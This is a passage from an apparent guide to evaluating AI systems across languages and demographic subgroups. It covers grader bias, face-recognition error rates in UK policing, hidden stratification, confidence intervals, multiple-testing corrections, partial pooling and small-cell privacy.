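Paying people to read thousands of answers in every language is expensive, so evaluators often use a language model as the grader. A grader that is weaker in one language can hide a real gap or invent one. Let *p* be the share of answers that are truly acceptable, *s* the share of acceptable answers that the grader passes, and *f* the share of unacceptable answers that it wrongly passes. Then

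measured rate = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

| Constructed example | Truly acceptable (*p*) | Acceptable answers passed (*s*) | Unacceptable answers passed (*f*) | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 98% | 10% | 89.2% |
| Language A | 80% | 98% | 60% | 90.4% |
| Language B | 90% | 88% | 10% | 80.2% |

The model is ten points worse in language A than in English, but the grader's scores make it look slightly better. In language B it is as good as in English but scores nine points lower. The grader misgrades 13.6% of answers in A and 11.8% in B, so similar error rates can distort a comparison in opposite directions.

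A report should therefore give *s* and *f* separately for each language, estimated from a sample that people have also graded. A reader can then recover the true rate as (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). The correction works poorly when the grader barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones. In language A, *s* − *f* is only 0.38, so a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a 2.6-point error in the corrected rate.

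Vij and colleagues found that an automatic grader disagreed with their human annotators on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, the disagreement was at most 5%. Japanese has far more digital text than Telugu, so the amount of text in a language does not reliably predict how well a grader will do.

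The disagreement was most often over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the grader passed. Such errors raise *f* and tend to hide gaps. In 21 of 496 Farsi cases, the English answer was acceptable but the Farsi one was not, usually because a mostly safe answer included an unsafe detail. The grader missed such details. The *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* survey likewise warns that automatic evaluation often overestimates performance in low-resource languages, and it found that many studies relied on a single grader.

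Graders also err in the other direction. One prompt asked for a ballad about a gunslinger who defends a town with illegal ammunition. The grader accepted the English ballad, with a hero named Caleb, but rejected a Farsi one with an Afghan-named hero. It also missed Farsi refusals that didn't come at the start of an answer. Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation, perhaps because a blunt "no" can seem impolite. An automatic count would therefore make the models look more compliant than they were.

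Human grading also has limits. Only one person graded the Farsi answers, and a model can get a good safety grade by misunderstanding the request. This happened in French, when a model garbled a coded question that it had instructions not to discuss. Reports should count incoherent and off-topic answers separately so that readers don't mistake them for safe behavior.

### Which language a figure describes

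A figure for Cantonese could refer to the prompts, the answers or the users. In the joint exercise, one model answered 50% of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin. The other answered 3% in English, 43% in Mandarin and 42% in a mixture of Cantonese and Mandarin. Cantonese was not on either model's list of supported languages.

Sorting those results by the language of the prompt would count the quality of English answers toward Cantonese, while sorting by the language of the answer would leave almost no results under Cantonese. It is usually better to sort by prompt and report the share of answers in the wrong language as a separate failure. Even then, people who write in English because the chatbot handles their own language badly will count as English users. Finding them requires asking users which language they would prefer.

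A language label can also be too broad. The Cantonese testers chose the Hong Kong dialect in traditional characters and found that machine translation often confused it with Mandarin. Software that labels both as "Chinese" would count them together. The Farsi testers used formal Farsi, although people may type to a chatbot informally. They suggested that future work include speakers of Dari and Tajik, two closely related variants. Messages that mix languages need their own category, or at least a stated rule for counting them. Otherwise, some will be counted twice and others missed.

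Evaluators also have to choose between translating a test and writing one in each language. Translation keeps the questions the same, which makes languages easier to compare, but it can make a question invalid. One prompt in the exercise concerned misuse of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The annotator for Cantonese judged answers in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired, so the prompt no longer tested anything harmful. Questions written separately in each language avoid such problems, but they may be easier or harder than the English ones. A report can use translated questions to compare languages and locally written ones to follow each language over time.

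### Why country is a poor stand-in for language

A company may know a user's country without having recorded the language of the conversation. An assistant might fail in 2% of English uses and 10% of Swahili uses in every country.

| Country | English uses | Swahili uses | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 198,000 | 2,000 | 4,160 | 2.1% |
| Kenya | 90,000 | 10,000 | 2,800 | 2.8% |
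| Tanzania | 4,000 | 16,000 | 1,680 | 8.4% |

Swahili speakers fare equally badly in all three countries, but a developer reading a report by country would look for a fault in Tanzania and see little sign of a problem in Kenya. Kenya's rate would also rise if more Kenyans began writing in Swahili, even if the assistant stayed the same.

Country still matters when the right answer depends on local law or services. Advice in Swahili that is correct in Kenya may be wrong in Tanzania. Finding these errors requires a separate figure for each language within each country. A similar breakdown was needed to find the failure for Spanish speakers at hospital C.

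"Country" can also mean the place a question is about. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) gives results by country in this sense. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. The models refused 14% of requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, where laws against criticising the authorities do not exist or are rarely enforced. They refused 34% of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which actively enforce such laws.

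Every prompt was in English and came from an Australian internet address. The Board chose English partly to keep differences in the models' language skills from distorting the comparison. The 34% therefore does not estimate how often a Thai speaker in Bangkok would be refused. Grouping the results by each place's main language would not help either, because it would combine Taiwan and China, which have very different speech laws.

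The Oversight Board identified refusals with automatic classifiers, which matched human judgements on 97% of a sample of 390 answers. Anyone repeating the test in Thai would have to check the classifiers again on Thai answers.

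## Choosing groups for subgroup evaluation

Companies usually know the hospital, city or language in which someone used their system. They are much less likely to know the person's ethnicity or skin tone, and someone also has to decide whether those are the right categories. Barocas and colleagues set out the choices involved in a subgroup evaluation, from its purpose to how the evaluator compares the groups' results.

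### Purpose and evaluator

An evaluation can show that a gap exists or look for its cause. Stanford researchers tested five commercial speech-recognition systems on Black and white speakers saying the same words, and the systems made more errors with the Black speakers. Because the words were the same, the gap probably came from the component that models sounds rather than the one that models word sequences.

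The evaluator should also decide whether the evaluation is exploratory or confirmatory. A confirmatory evaluation starts from a stated hypothesis and accounts for everything else that could affect performance. A gap found in an exploratory evaluation is a reason to investigate further. Barocas and colleagues regard most well-known evaluations as exploratory. In 2019, for example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that face recognition missed more matches for Asian people than for Black or white people, but noted that the time between the two photos being compared might explain the gap.

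Developers can test each component before release, but they seldom publish the results. Outsiders are more credible, but they often see only a system's inputs and outputs. Either can miss failures by testing too small a part of the system. For example, a face-recognition system has to detect a face before identifying it, so a test that uses only photos in which the system has already detected a face will miss every detection failure.

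### Why single attributes are not enough

Race and gender matter because people face discrimination over them, but they are social categories that an evaluator can't reliably determine from a photo. Skin tone is easier to observe and may be closer to what affects a camera, but results by skin tone don't directly measure differences by race.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru grouped people by skin tone and gender together. They tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photo, using 1,270 photos of members of parliament from three African and three European countries.

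| Error rate | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3% | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Women | 10.7% | 20.3% | 21.3% |
| People with darker skin | 12.9% | 22.4% | 16.5% |
| Women with darker skin | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Men with darker skin | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Women with lighter skin | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Men with lighter skin | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

IBM's system had an error rate of 20.3% for women and 22.4% for people with darker skin, but it was wrong about more than a third of women with darker skin. A report by gender alone or skin tone alone would have hidden this. Face++ did equally well on men of either skin tone, and almost all its errors on people with darker skin were on women.

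When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a 2019 paper, the error rate for women with darker skin had fallen at the three companies that *Gender Shades* had named, to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon, which *Gender Shades* had not tested, had a rate of 31.4%.

NIST's 2019 tests covered systems that identify people instead of guessing their gender. False matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others, while missed matches varied much less. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference between groups. Whether an evaluator finds a gap between groups therefore depends on the algorithm and on which error the evaluator counts.

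### Groups that nobody listed

Checking every attribute separately can miss even an extreme failure. In 2018 Michael Kearns, Seth Neel and colleagues gave an example of a system that looks perfectly even on each attribute and is completely uneven on the combinations. Suppose a lender's system approves every younger man and every older woman, and nobody else:

| Approved | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
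| Under 40 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| 40 and over | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| All ages | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes unmanageable. If each attribute can be yes, no or ignored, *k* attributes define 3ᵏ − 1 groups, or 8 for two attributes and 59,048 for ten. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated group is, in general, as hard as a learning problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient solution, although approximate methods often work in practice. Their measure of unfairness multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. This weighting stops tiny groups from dominating the results by chance, but it also means that a gap of 50 percentage points for 1% of people counts the same as a gap of one point for half of them.

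Sometimes the failing group depends on a feature that nobody recorded. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, Jared Dunnmon and colleagues called this hidden stratification in 2020. One of their examples was a model that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays with an overall AUC of 0.87. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, so the model did worse on the patients who still needed a diagnosis. The dataset had no label for drains, so the researchers had to add one.

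Slice discovery methods try to find such groups automatically, without labels that identify them. Domino, which Sabri Eyuboglu, Maya Varma and colleagues published in 2022, converts each image into a list of numbers so that similar images have similar numbers. It then looks for clusters of similar images on which the model makes many mistakes, and suggests a description of each cluster in words. Domino needs only one model, while OODSelect compares hundreds.

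Domino found 36% of the 1,235 failing groups in tests where the researchers knew the groups in advance. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that no group is failing. The search cannot find a group if the list of numbers does not capture the relevant feature, such as a thin drain at the edge of an X-ray. Barocas and colleagues warn that searches over many variables can also overfit, picking up patterns that exist only by chance in one dataset. To check for this, an evaluator can search one half of the data, define each suspicious group in terms a person could apply, and measure the failure rate again in the other half.

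### Finding data when group labels are missing

An evaluator can reuse an existing dataset, collect data from the web, use records from the deployed system or recruit new people. Existing datasets are cheap, but they can contain too few people from some groups. Buolamwini and Gebru had to build their own face dataset because darker-skinned women made up less than 8% of the pictures in each of two standard ones they checked. Recruiting people costs much more, but it lets the evaluator balance the groups and ask for consent.

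A deployment report will usually need the system's own records, because only they can show what happened to the people who have already used it. These records often don't include users' race, gender or disability. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, interviewed and ran workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The practitioners described a conflict between company privacy rules, which kept them from collecting personal data, and growing demands to test for unfairness. Many had little experience of collecting demographic data, and some would have had to change their agreements with customers before collecting it.

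Several teams considered asking colleagues to volunteer their own data, which is quick and gives the company consent. But one practitioner pointed out that this would cover only people who "type like us, talk like us". Tests on such data could miss that a system works badly for many users outside the company.

Another option is to infer each person's group from a name, a photo or a voice. Barocas and colleagues object that this imposes labels on people and can be inaccurate. It can also shrink a real gap. Suppose a system fails 10% of the time for group B and 2% of the time for everyone else. If 30% of the people whom the software labels as B are not in B, and 5% of those it labels as not B are, the measured rates will be

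labelled B: 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2% = 7.6%

labelled not B: 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 2.4%

The gap falls from 8 points to 5.2. This assumes that labelling mistakes are unrelated to the system's failures. If software guessed a speaker's background from a strong accent, and the system failed mainly on strong accents, the measured gap could instead be too large.

Asking a random sample of users about themselves is usually better than guessing everyone's group. Users who decline to answer should have their own row in the report, with their number and failure rate, because they may fare differently from those who answer.

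### Which error to count: UK police searches

The choice of metric has had serious consequences in British policing. Police forces use the Police National Database to compare photos of unknown suspects, from sources such as security cameras, with photos taken in custody. They search some 19 million images about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the matching algorithm. A search can list only photos that score above a set similarity threshold.

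The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports those tests. The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images, balanced by sex and across three ethnic groups. In 3,914 searches, the volunteer's own picture was not in the database, so any result was a false match. The table shows the share of those searches that produced a false match and, below it, the share of other searches in which the algorithm found the right person.

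| | Threshold 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False matches** | | | | | |
| All volunteers | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
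| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| **Right person found** | | | | | |
| All volunteers | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the rate was 5.5% for Black volunteers and 3.8% for women. Either figure would hide the 9.9% rate for Black women, and the figure for Black volunteers would also hide the 0.4% rate for Black men. The 9.9% comes from only 60 people, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%.

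A lower threshold can look more or less fair depending on whether the report expresses the gap as a ratio or a difference. At 0.8, the rate for Black women is about 100 times the rate for white women, and the difference is about 10 percentage points. At 0.7, the rate is only about five times as high, but the difference is 57 points. Barocas and colleagues note that both measures are legitimate. A report should give the rates for each group so readers can calculate either one.

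Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false match in the test, but the rate of correct matches then differed by group. The algorithm found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for white volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers. Who is harmed by a missed match depends on the search, since it may spare a suspect or leave a missing person unidentified.

A false match harms the person in the database, whom police may then investigate, rather than the person in the search photo. The two usually belong to the same group, so the mix of people in the search photos also affects who is harmed. The laboratory estimated who would appear as the top false match at a threshold of 0.7 if the people in the search photos had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people under arrest.

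| | Share of search photos | Share of top false matches |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.7% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7.2% | 27% |
| Black women | 1.0% | 9% |
| Black men | 8.6% | 16% |
| White women | 13.3% | 14% |
| White men | 69.2% | 29% |

White men receive the most false matches because they are in most of the photos, but Black women receive about nine times as many as expected from their share of photos. With this mix of photos, 13% of searches return at least one false match, compared with 34% when all groups have equal weight. A police force could therefore truthfully publish the 13% figure even though the algorithm is no better for Black women.

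### What the police disclosed

According to the Home Office summary, the algorithm finds the right person in more than 99% of searches at the threshold police use, if that person is in the database. The summary says the algorithm is more likely to list some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances", without giving the rates. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office and police chiefs refused to disclose the threshold. If the 99% comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold is probably 0.8 or lower, because the figure at 0.85 was 97.4%. Rates in real use may differ because the police database is about 100 times the size of the test database, which gives each photo more chances of a false match, and because security-camera images are often worse than the volunteers' photos.

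Wilding and Boffey found that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold to reduce it. They reversed the decision the next month, after forces complained that searches were producing fewer leads. The share of searches with a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, but those figures include false matches. To judge how much the higher threshold hurt investigations, the police needed to know how many of the lost leads would have been correct.

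The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, heard about the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

The Home Office relies on trained staff to check every result. In November 2026, the police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's coverage, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectors also said the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. That month, the government announced plans for an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

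These results apply to version 5.5 of Cognitec's software. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reports that version 5.9 was already available and that Cognitec says its upgrades have reduced bias. The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from another company, Idemia, as a replacement. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) says the Idemia algorithm has settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance". That is encouraging, but the rates may still differ between groups. The laboratory also found no significant variation in the old algorithm's false matches at 0.85, where the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women.

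### A tiny rate with an uneven distribution

London's Metropolitan Police also uses live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports a false alert rate of 0.0003%, or ten people, from more than three million faces over about a year. Officers spoke to six of the ten for less than five minutes each, did not stop the other four, and arrested none. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten were Black.

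The first figure is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces, nearly all of which belong to people who never trigger an alert. The second is how the false alerts split between groups. A third figure, the share of alerts that were wrong, matters most to an officer deciding whether to stop someone. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, gives 2,067 true alerts out of 2,077, so about one in 208 was false.

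None of these gives the risk for a Black passer-by, which depends on how many Black people walked past the cameras. The force's announcement does not say. With three million faces, the possibilities vary widely:

| Black people's share of faces scanned | False alerts for Black people | False alerts for everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5%, their share of London's population in 2021 | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 1.3 million | 26 |
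| 40% | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 900,000 | 6 |
| 80% | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 300,000 | 1 |

The true share may well be above 13.5%. More than half of the 2024 deployments were in areas with a higher proportion of Black residents, according to a London Assembly member's statement on the Greater London Authority website. The watchlist could also matter, because if it includes many Black people, a Black passer-by has more chances to resemble someone on it.

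The force says the imbalance is not statistically significant and the sample is very small. But even a small sample can be informative when the split is this lopsided. If every passer-by were equally likely to trigger a false alert, eight out of ten false alerts falling on Black people would be significant at the usual 5% level unless Black people made up at least 44% of passers-by. The force could settle this by estimating that share from a sample of passers-by at each site.

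Laboratory evidence does not settle whether the system is biased either. Biometric Update reports that the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 test of the live facial recognition system found significantly more false matches for Black people at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56. The Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.6 in the year its report covers. Pete Fussey, a professor who formerly reviewed the force's use of the technology, says the test does not support the force's claims that the system is free of bias.

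### When a gap does not mean what it seems

Pfohl and colleagues show that an evaluator can be wrong to treat a gap between groups' rates as unfair, or equal rates as fair, even with unlimited data.

Suppose a model predicts which patients will return to hospital within a month. Some patients are clear cases with a 5% chance of returning, and others are uncertain cases with a 40% chance. The most accurate prediction any model could make from the same information is "will not return" for every patient, which is wrong for 5% of the clear cases and 40% of the uncertain ones.

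| Group | Clear cases | Uncertain cases | Lowest possible error rate | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 26% | 26% |
| C | 100% | 0% | 5% | 12% |

The model makes more than twice as many errors for group B as for group A, but retraining it on the same information would not help. Group C has the same error rate as A, although a better model could cut C's errors by more than half. An evaluator who looked only at the final column would investigate B instead of C.

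Pfohl and colleagues' remedy is a controlled evaluation, a form of standardisation. The evaluator reweights the whole population to match one group's mix of cases, then compares performance on the reweighted population with that group's actual performance. If the population contained only groups A and B, reweighting it to B's mix would give an error rate of 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 40% = 26%. This is the same as B's, so the mix of cases explains B's higher error rate.

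The researchers tried this on US census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups on two prediction tasks. When the model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, differences in people's recorded characteristics explained much of the performance gap between groups. When it predicted who had public health insurance, those differences generally did not explain much of the gap, and adding race or ethnicity to the model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly every group. The same characteristics can therefore predict different outcomes in different groups, and a model that ignores group membership may perform worse for some of them.

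A controlled evaluation shows whether a model is equally accurate on similar cases in each group, but it doesn't show whether the model is accurate enough. If a poor model got 30% of clear cases and 60% of uncertain ones wrong in both A and B, the difference after reweighting would still be zero. A gap explained by the mix of cases may still be a problem, because group B's patients get worse predictions and the hospital might be able to collect information that makes their cases clearer.

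Biased sampling is harder to correct because the missing cases can raise or lower the result. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have a disease, and a screening tool catches 80 in one group and 50 in the other. In the second group, 40 of the 50 people it missed cannot afford another appointment, so no doctor records their disease.

| | Cases caught | Actual cases | Actual recall | Recorded cases | Measured recall |
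|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80 | 100 | 80% | 100 | 80% |
| Second group | 50 | 100 | 50% | 60 | 83% |

The tool appears to work slightly better for the group in which it actually works worse. Reweighting the recorded cases cannot recover the 40 missing ones. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that such comparisons may be invalid unless the evaluator states how people came to be in the data. The hospital could check for missing cases by offering free follow-up to a random sample of people the tool did not flag.

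### Why the work fails inside companies

A company can have a sound method and still test the wrong groups. Madaio and colleagues found that teams identified far more affected groups than they could test. The teams chose which groups to test based on how severe the harm seemed, how easy it would be to collect data or fix the problem, the risk of bad publicity, and the needs of customers and markets. Except for severity, these criteria favour groups that are already well represented in the data or that the company already wants to please.

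Similar pressures shaped the choice of metric. A team that built a fraud detector had to balance the interests of the money-transfer companies that bought it, the government auditors who wanted strict checks and the people whose payments it might wrongly block. The team brought the companies and auditors together but did not include those people. Its technical manager said that "the customer defines what is the best metric". A member of a text-prediction team said the company judged features by how much people used them, which did not show whether the features helped.

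Most teams also had no routine way to consult the people at risk, so they relied on their own members' experience to decide who might be harmed. Pressure to launch in many countries at once left little time to learn which groups were disadvantaged in each. The workshops had two sessions, two to six weeks apart. The researchers encouraged teams to continue planning between sessions, but none of the seven teams that took part in both had discussed it.

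The study covered only three companies, and most of the teams worked on language technology, so it cannot show how common these problems are. But readers can look for signs of them in a deployment report, which should name the groups that the evaluators considered but did not test, explain each omission and identify who chose the metric.

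## Handling small groups

Every split leaves fewer cases in each group. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) drew a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients from US hospital records. It contained 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Dividing the sample by sex, age band and ethnicity produced 32 groups. Eight had fewer than ten patients, and nearly half had fewer than 25. Evaluators who skip such groups, or merge them into "other", may miss the worst failures, but evaluating them separately brings wide uncertainty, false alarms and risks to privacy.

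### How much a small count can show

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. For failure rates, the Wilson interval works well even when the numbers are small. If a system fails in a share *p* of *n* uses, and *z* is 1.96, the interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Failures | Observed rate | 95% interval |
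|---|---|---|
| 4 of 50 | 8% | 3.2% to 18.8% |
| 40 of 500 | 8% | 5.9% to 10.7% |
| 400 of 5,000 | 8% | 7.3% to 8.8% |

With ten times as many cases, the confidence interval is only about a third as wide. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is unreliable when failures are rare. With no failures, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, even though the system could still fail.

If a system has had no failures in *n* uses, the rule of three gives a quick upper bound on its true failure rate, which could still be as high as about 3/*n*. The rule works because a system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of having no failures in 300 uses (0.99³⁰⁰). The true rate could therefore be about 1% after 300 uses without a failure, or about 10% after 30.

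These formulas assume that cases are independent. Herlihy and colleagues also used a speech-recognition dataset with 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers, or about 41 each. A system that handles one person's accent poorly will probably fail on many of that person's recordings. If each person contributes *m* cases, and the correlation between failures for the same person is *ρ*, then *n* cases carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent cases. With a correlation of 0.1, the 4,282 recordings would be equivalent to about 860 independent ones.

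Comparing two groups takes more data than many people expect. The table shows how many cases each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| True failure rates | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 2% and 3% | about 3,800 |
| 2% and 4% | about 1,140 |
| 2% and 10% | about 140 |
| 2% and 20% | about 50 |

If the 2% rate is well established from a very large number of uses, the group with the 4% rate needs only about 480 cases.

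In the three-hospital example, Spanish speakers at hospital C accounted for 2% of all uses. A random sample would need 57,000 uses to include 1,140 of theirs. But a much smaller sample could reveal a problem as large as their 20% failure rate. Four failures in 20 uses give an interval from 8% to 42%, which is too wide to measure the rate precisely but lies well above 2%.

Grading every use removes sampling error from a figure about the past. A reader who wants to know how the system will perform next quarter still needs an uncertainty interval, which is why Waymo's two crashes in Austin showed so little about its future performance.

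### False alarms when testing many groups

Suppose an evaluator compares 20 groups with the average and flags any difference that is significant at the 5% level. Even if the system works equally well for all 20, the evaluator will flag one group by chance on average, and the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if the tests are independent.

The common corrections all start from each group's p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the group were really no different. Suppose the five smallest p-values among the 20 groups are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.012, and the rest are above 0.05.

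| Method | Rule | Groups flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Flag every p-value below 0.05 | 5 |
| Bonferroni | Flag every p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025 | 1 |
| Holm | Compare the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large | 1 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Find the highest rank *i* at which the *i*th smallest p-value is at most *i* × 0.0025, and flag every group up to that rank | 5 |

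Bonferroni and Holm keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. Holm sometimes flags more groups, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity. Benjamini–Hochberg gives a weaker guarantee, that on average no more than 5% of flags will be false. This holds for independent tests and some kinds of dependent ones.

The stricter corrections miss more real differences in failure rates. With 1,140 cases in each group, an uncorrected test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 4% failure rate and a 2% one. With the Bonferroni threshold for 20 groups, the chance falls to 41%. Restoring it to 80% would take about 2,170 cases in each group.

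An evaluator can often do better by testing every group once without correction, then retesting only the flagged groups on new data. If the system works equally well for all 20 groups, the chance that at least one fails both tests is just under 5%. A group with a true failure rate of 4% has a 64% chance of being caught (0.8 × 0.8), compared with 41% under Bonferroni.

The right correction depends on what happens to a flagged group. If a flag only leads someone to read more cases, a false alarm does little harm and Benjamini–Hochberg is usually strict enough. Holm is safer for a public accusation of discrimination. Either way, the correction has to cover every group the evaluator examined. A company that tests 200 groups and publishes 20 should correct for 200.

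Another approach is to test whether the groups differ at all before looking for the worst one. Herlihy and colleagues did this for a model that predicted which diabetes patients would soon return to hospital. Accuracy and the false positive rate varied with race, age and sex, even after they adjusted for differences in patients' medical histories. They detected no variation in the share of returning patients that the model missed, but they attribute this to small samples and warn against reading it as evidence of equal performance.

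### Partial pooling

A small group's own rate is noisy, while the overall rate is stable but may not describe the group. Partial pooling combines the two:

estimate = *w* × group's rate + (1 − *w*) × overall rate, where *w* = *n* / (*n* + *k*)

Suppose a system fails in 4 of a group's 50 uses, or 8%, the overall failure rate is 2%, and *k* is 200. Then *w* is 50/250, or 0.2, and the estimate is 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.2%. Adding 200 imaginary uses that fail at the overall rate gives the same result, 8 failures in 250 uses. With 5,000 real uses, *w* would be 0.96, and the estimate would stay close to the group's own rate.

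The value of *k* should reflect how much the groups' true rates differ. A common choice is

*k* = overall rate × (1 − overall rate) / *τ*²

where *τ* is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups.

| Standard deviation of true rates | *k* | Estimate for 4 failures in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | 784 | 2.4% |
| 1 percentage point | 196 | 3.2% |
| 3 percentage points | 22 | 6.2% |

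Nobody can observe the true rates, so analysts estimate *τ* by subtracting the variation that chance would produce from the variation between the observed rates. If chance could explain all the variation, the estimate of *τ* is zero and every group's estimate is the overall rate. This can happen because the groups are alike or because there is too little data to show that they differ. A vendor could also make a bad group look ordinary by choosing a large *k*, so a report should state *k* and how the analyst set it.

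Partial pooling works badly for a group whose failures have a separate cause. In the sample of 20 Spanish-language uses at hospital C, four failed. The overall failure rate is 2.36%, so with *k* at 200 the estimate is 4.0%, when the true rate is 20%. Estimates for small groups move furthest towards the overall rate, which mostly reflects the largest groups, so the method tends to make a system that works poorly for minorities look better than it is.

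A report can guard against this by printing the raw count and its interval next to the pooled estimate, and running tests on the raw counts. At the overall failure rate, four or more failures in 20 uses would happen about once in 900 samples. That is significant even after a Bonferroni correction for the six combinations of hospital and language.

### Borrowing from similar groups

Structured regression, which Herlihy and colleagues propose, supplements a small group's data mainly with data from similar groups. For example, an estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can draw on data from other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. Moving every group towards the same average doesn't account for these similarities.

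The method fits a regression to the groups' observed rates. Its inputs are each group's race, age and sex, some averages from its medical records, and a separate term for each group that lets its rate differ from what the other inputs predict. A penalty pulls all these effects towards zero. With no penalty, the regression returns each group's raw rate, and with a very large one it gives every group the same rate. The researchers set the penalty by cross-validation, choosing the value that gives the best predictions on data left out of the fitting.

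To test the method, they treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the truth, repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 and estimated six performance measures for each of the 32 groups. Structured regression and two older forms of partial pooling were all much more accurate than the raw rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression tended to be best for those small groups, while one of the older methods was slightly better for large ones. An analyst without the time to build a regression would therefore lose little accuracy by using an older form of partial pooling.

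The regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Narrowing an interval by 20% would otherwise take about 56% more data. Miller and colleagues' earlier Bayesian method gave even narrower intervals, but those intervals missed the true value too often.

The researchers judged accuracy by the average error across groups. A method can do well on that measure and still badly underestimate one unusual group, so good test results do not remove the need to publish raw counts.

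### How small cells identify people

A table without names can still reveal something about a person. Suppose a clinic reports how many patients mentioned suicidal thoughts to its chatbot, and withholds any row with fewer than ten patients:

| Language | Patients | Mentioned suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 410 | 21 |
| Spanish | 86 | 5 |
| Korean | withheld | withheld |
| All | 500 | 30 |

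Subtracting the first two rows from the total shows that there were four Korean-speaking patients and that all four mentioned suicidal thoughts. Anyone who knows that a neighbour is one of them has learned something very private.

The minimum of ten is a suppression threshold, a count below which the publisher withholds a figure. For the threshold to protect a small group, the clinic also has to withhold a second row or the total. If it withholds the Spanish row too, a reader can work out only that nine of 90 patients in the two groups mentioned suicidal thoughts. Readers also lose the figure for 86 Spanish speakers, which was safe to publish by itself. The clinic also has to check its earlier reports, because subtracting last month's running total from this month's can expose a small group in the same way.

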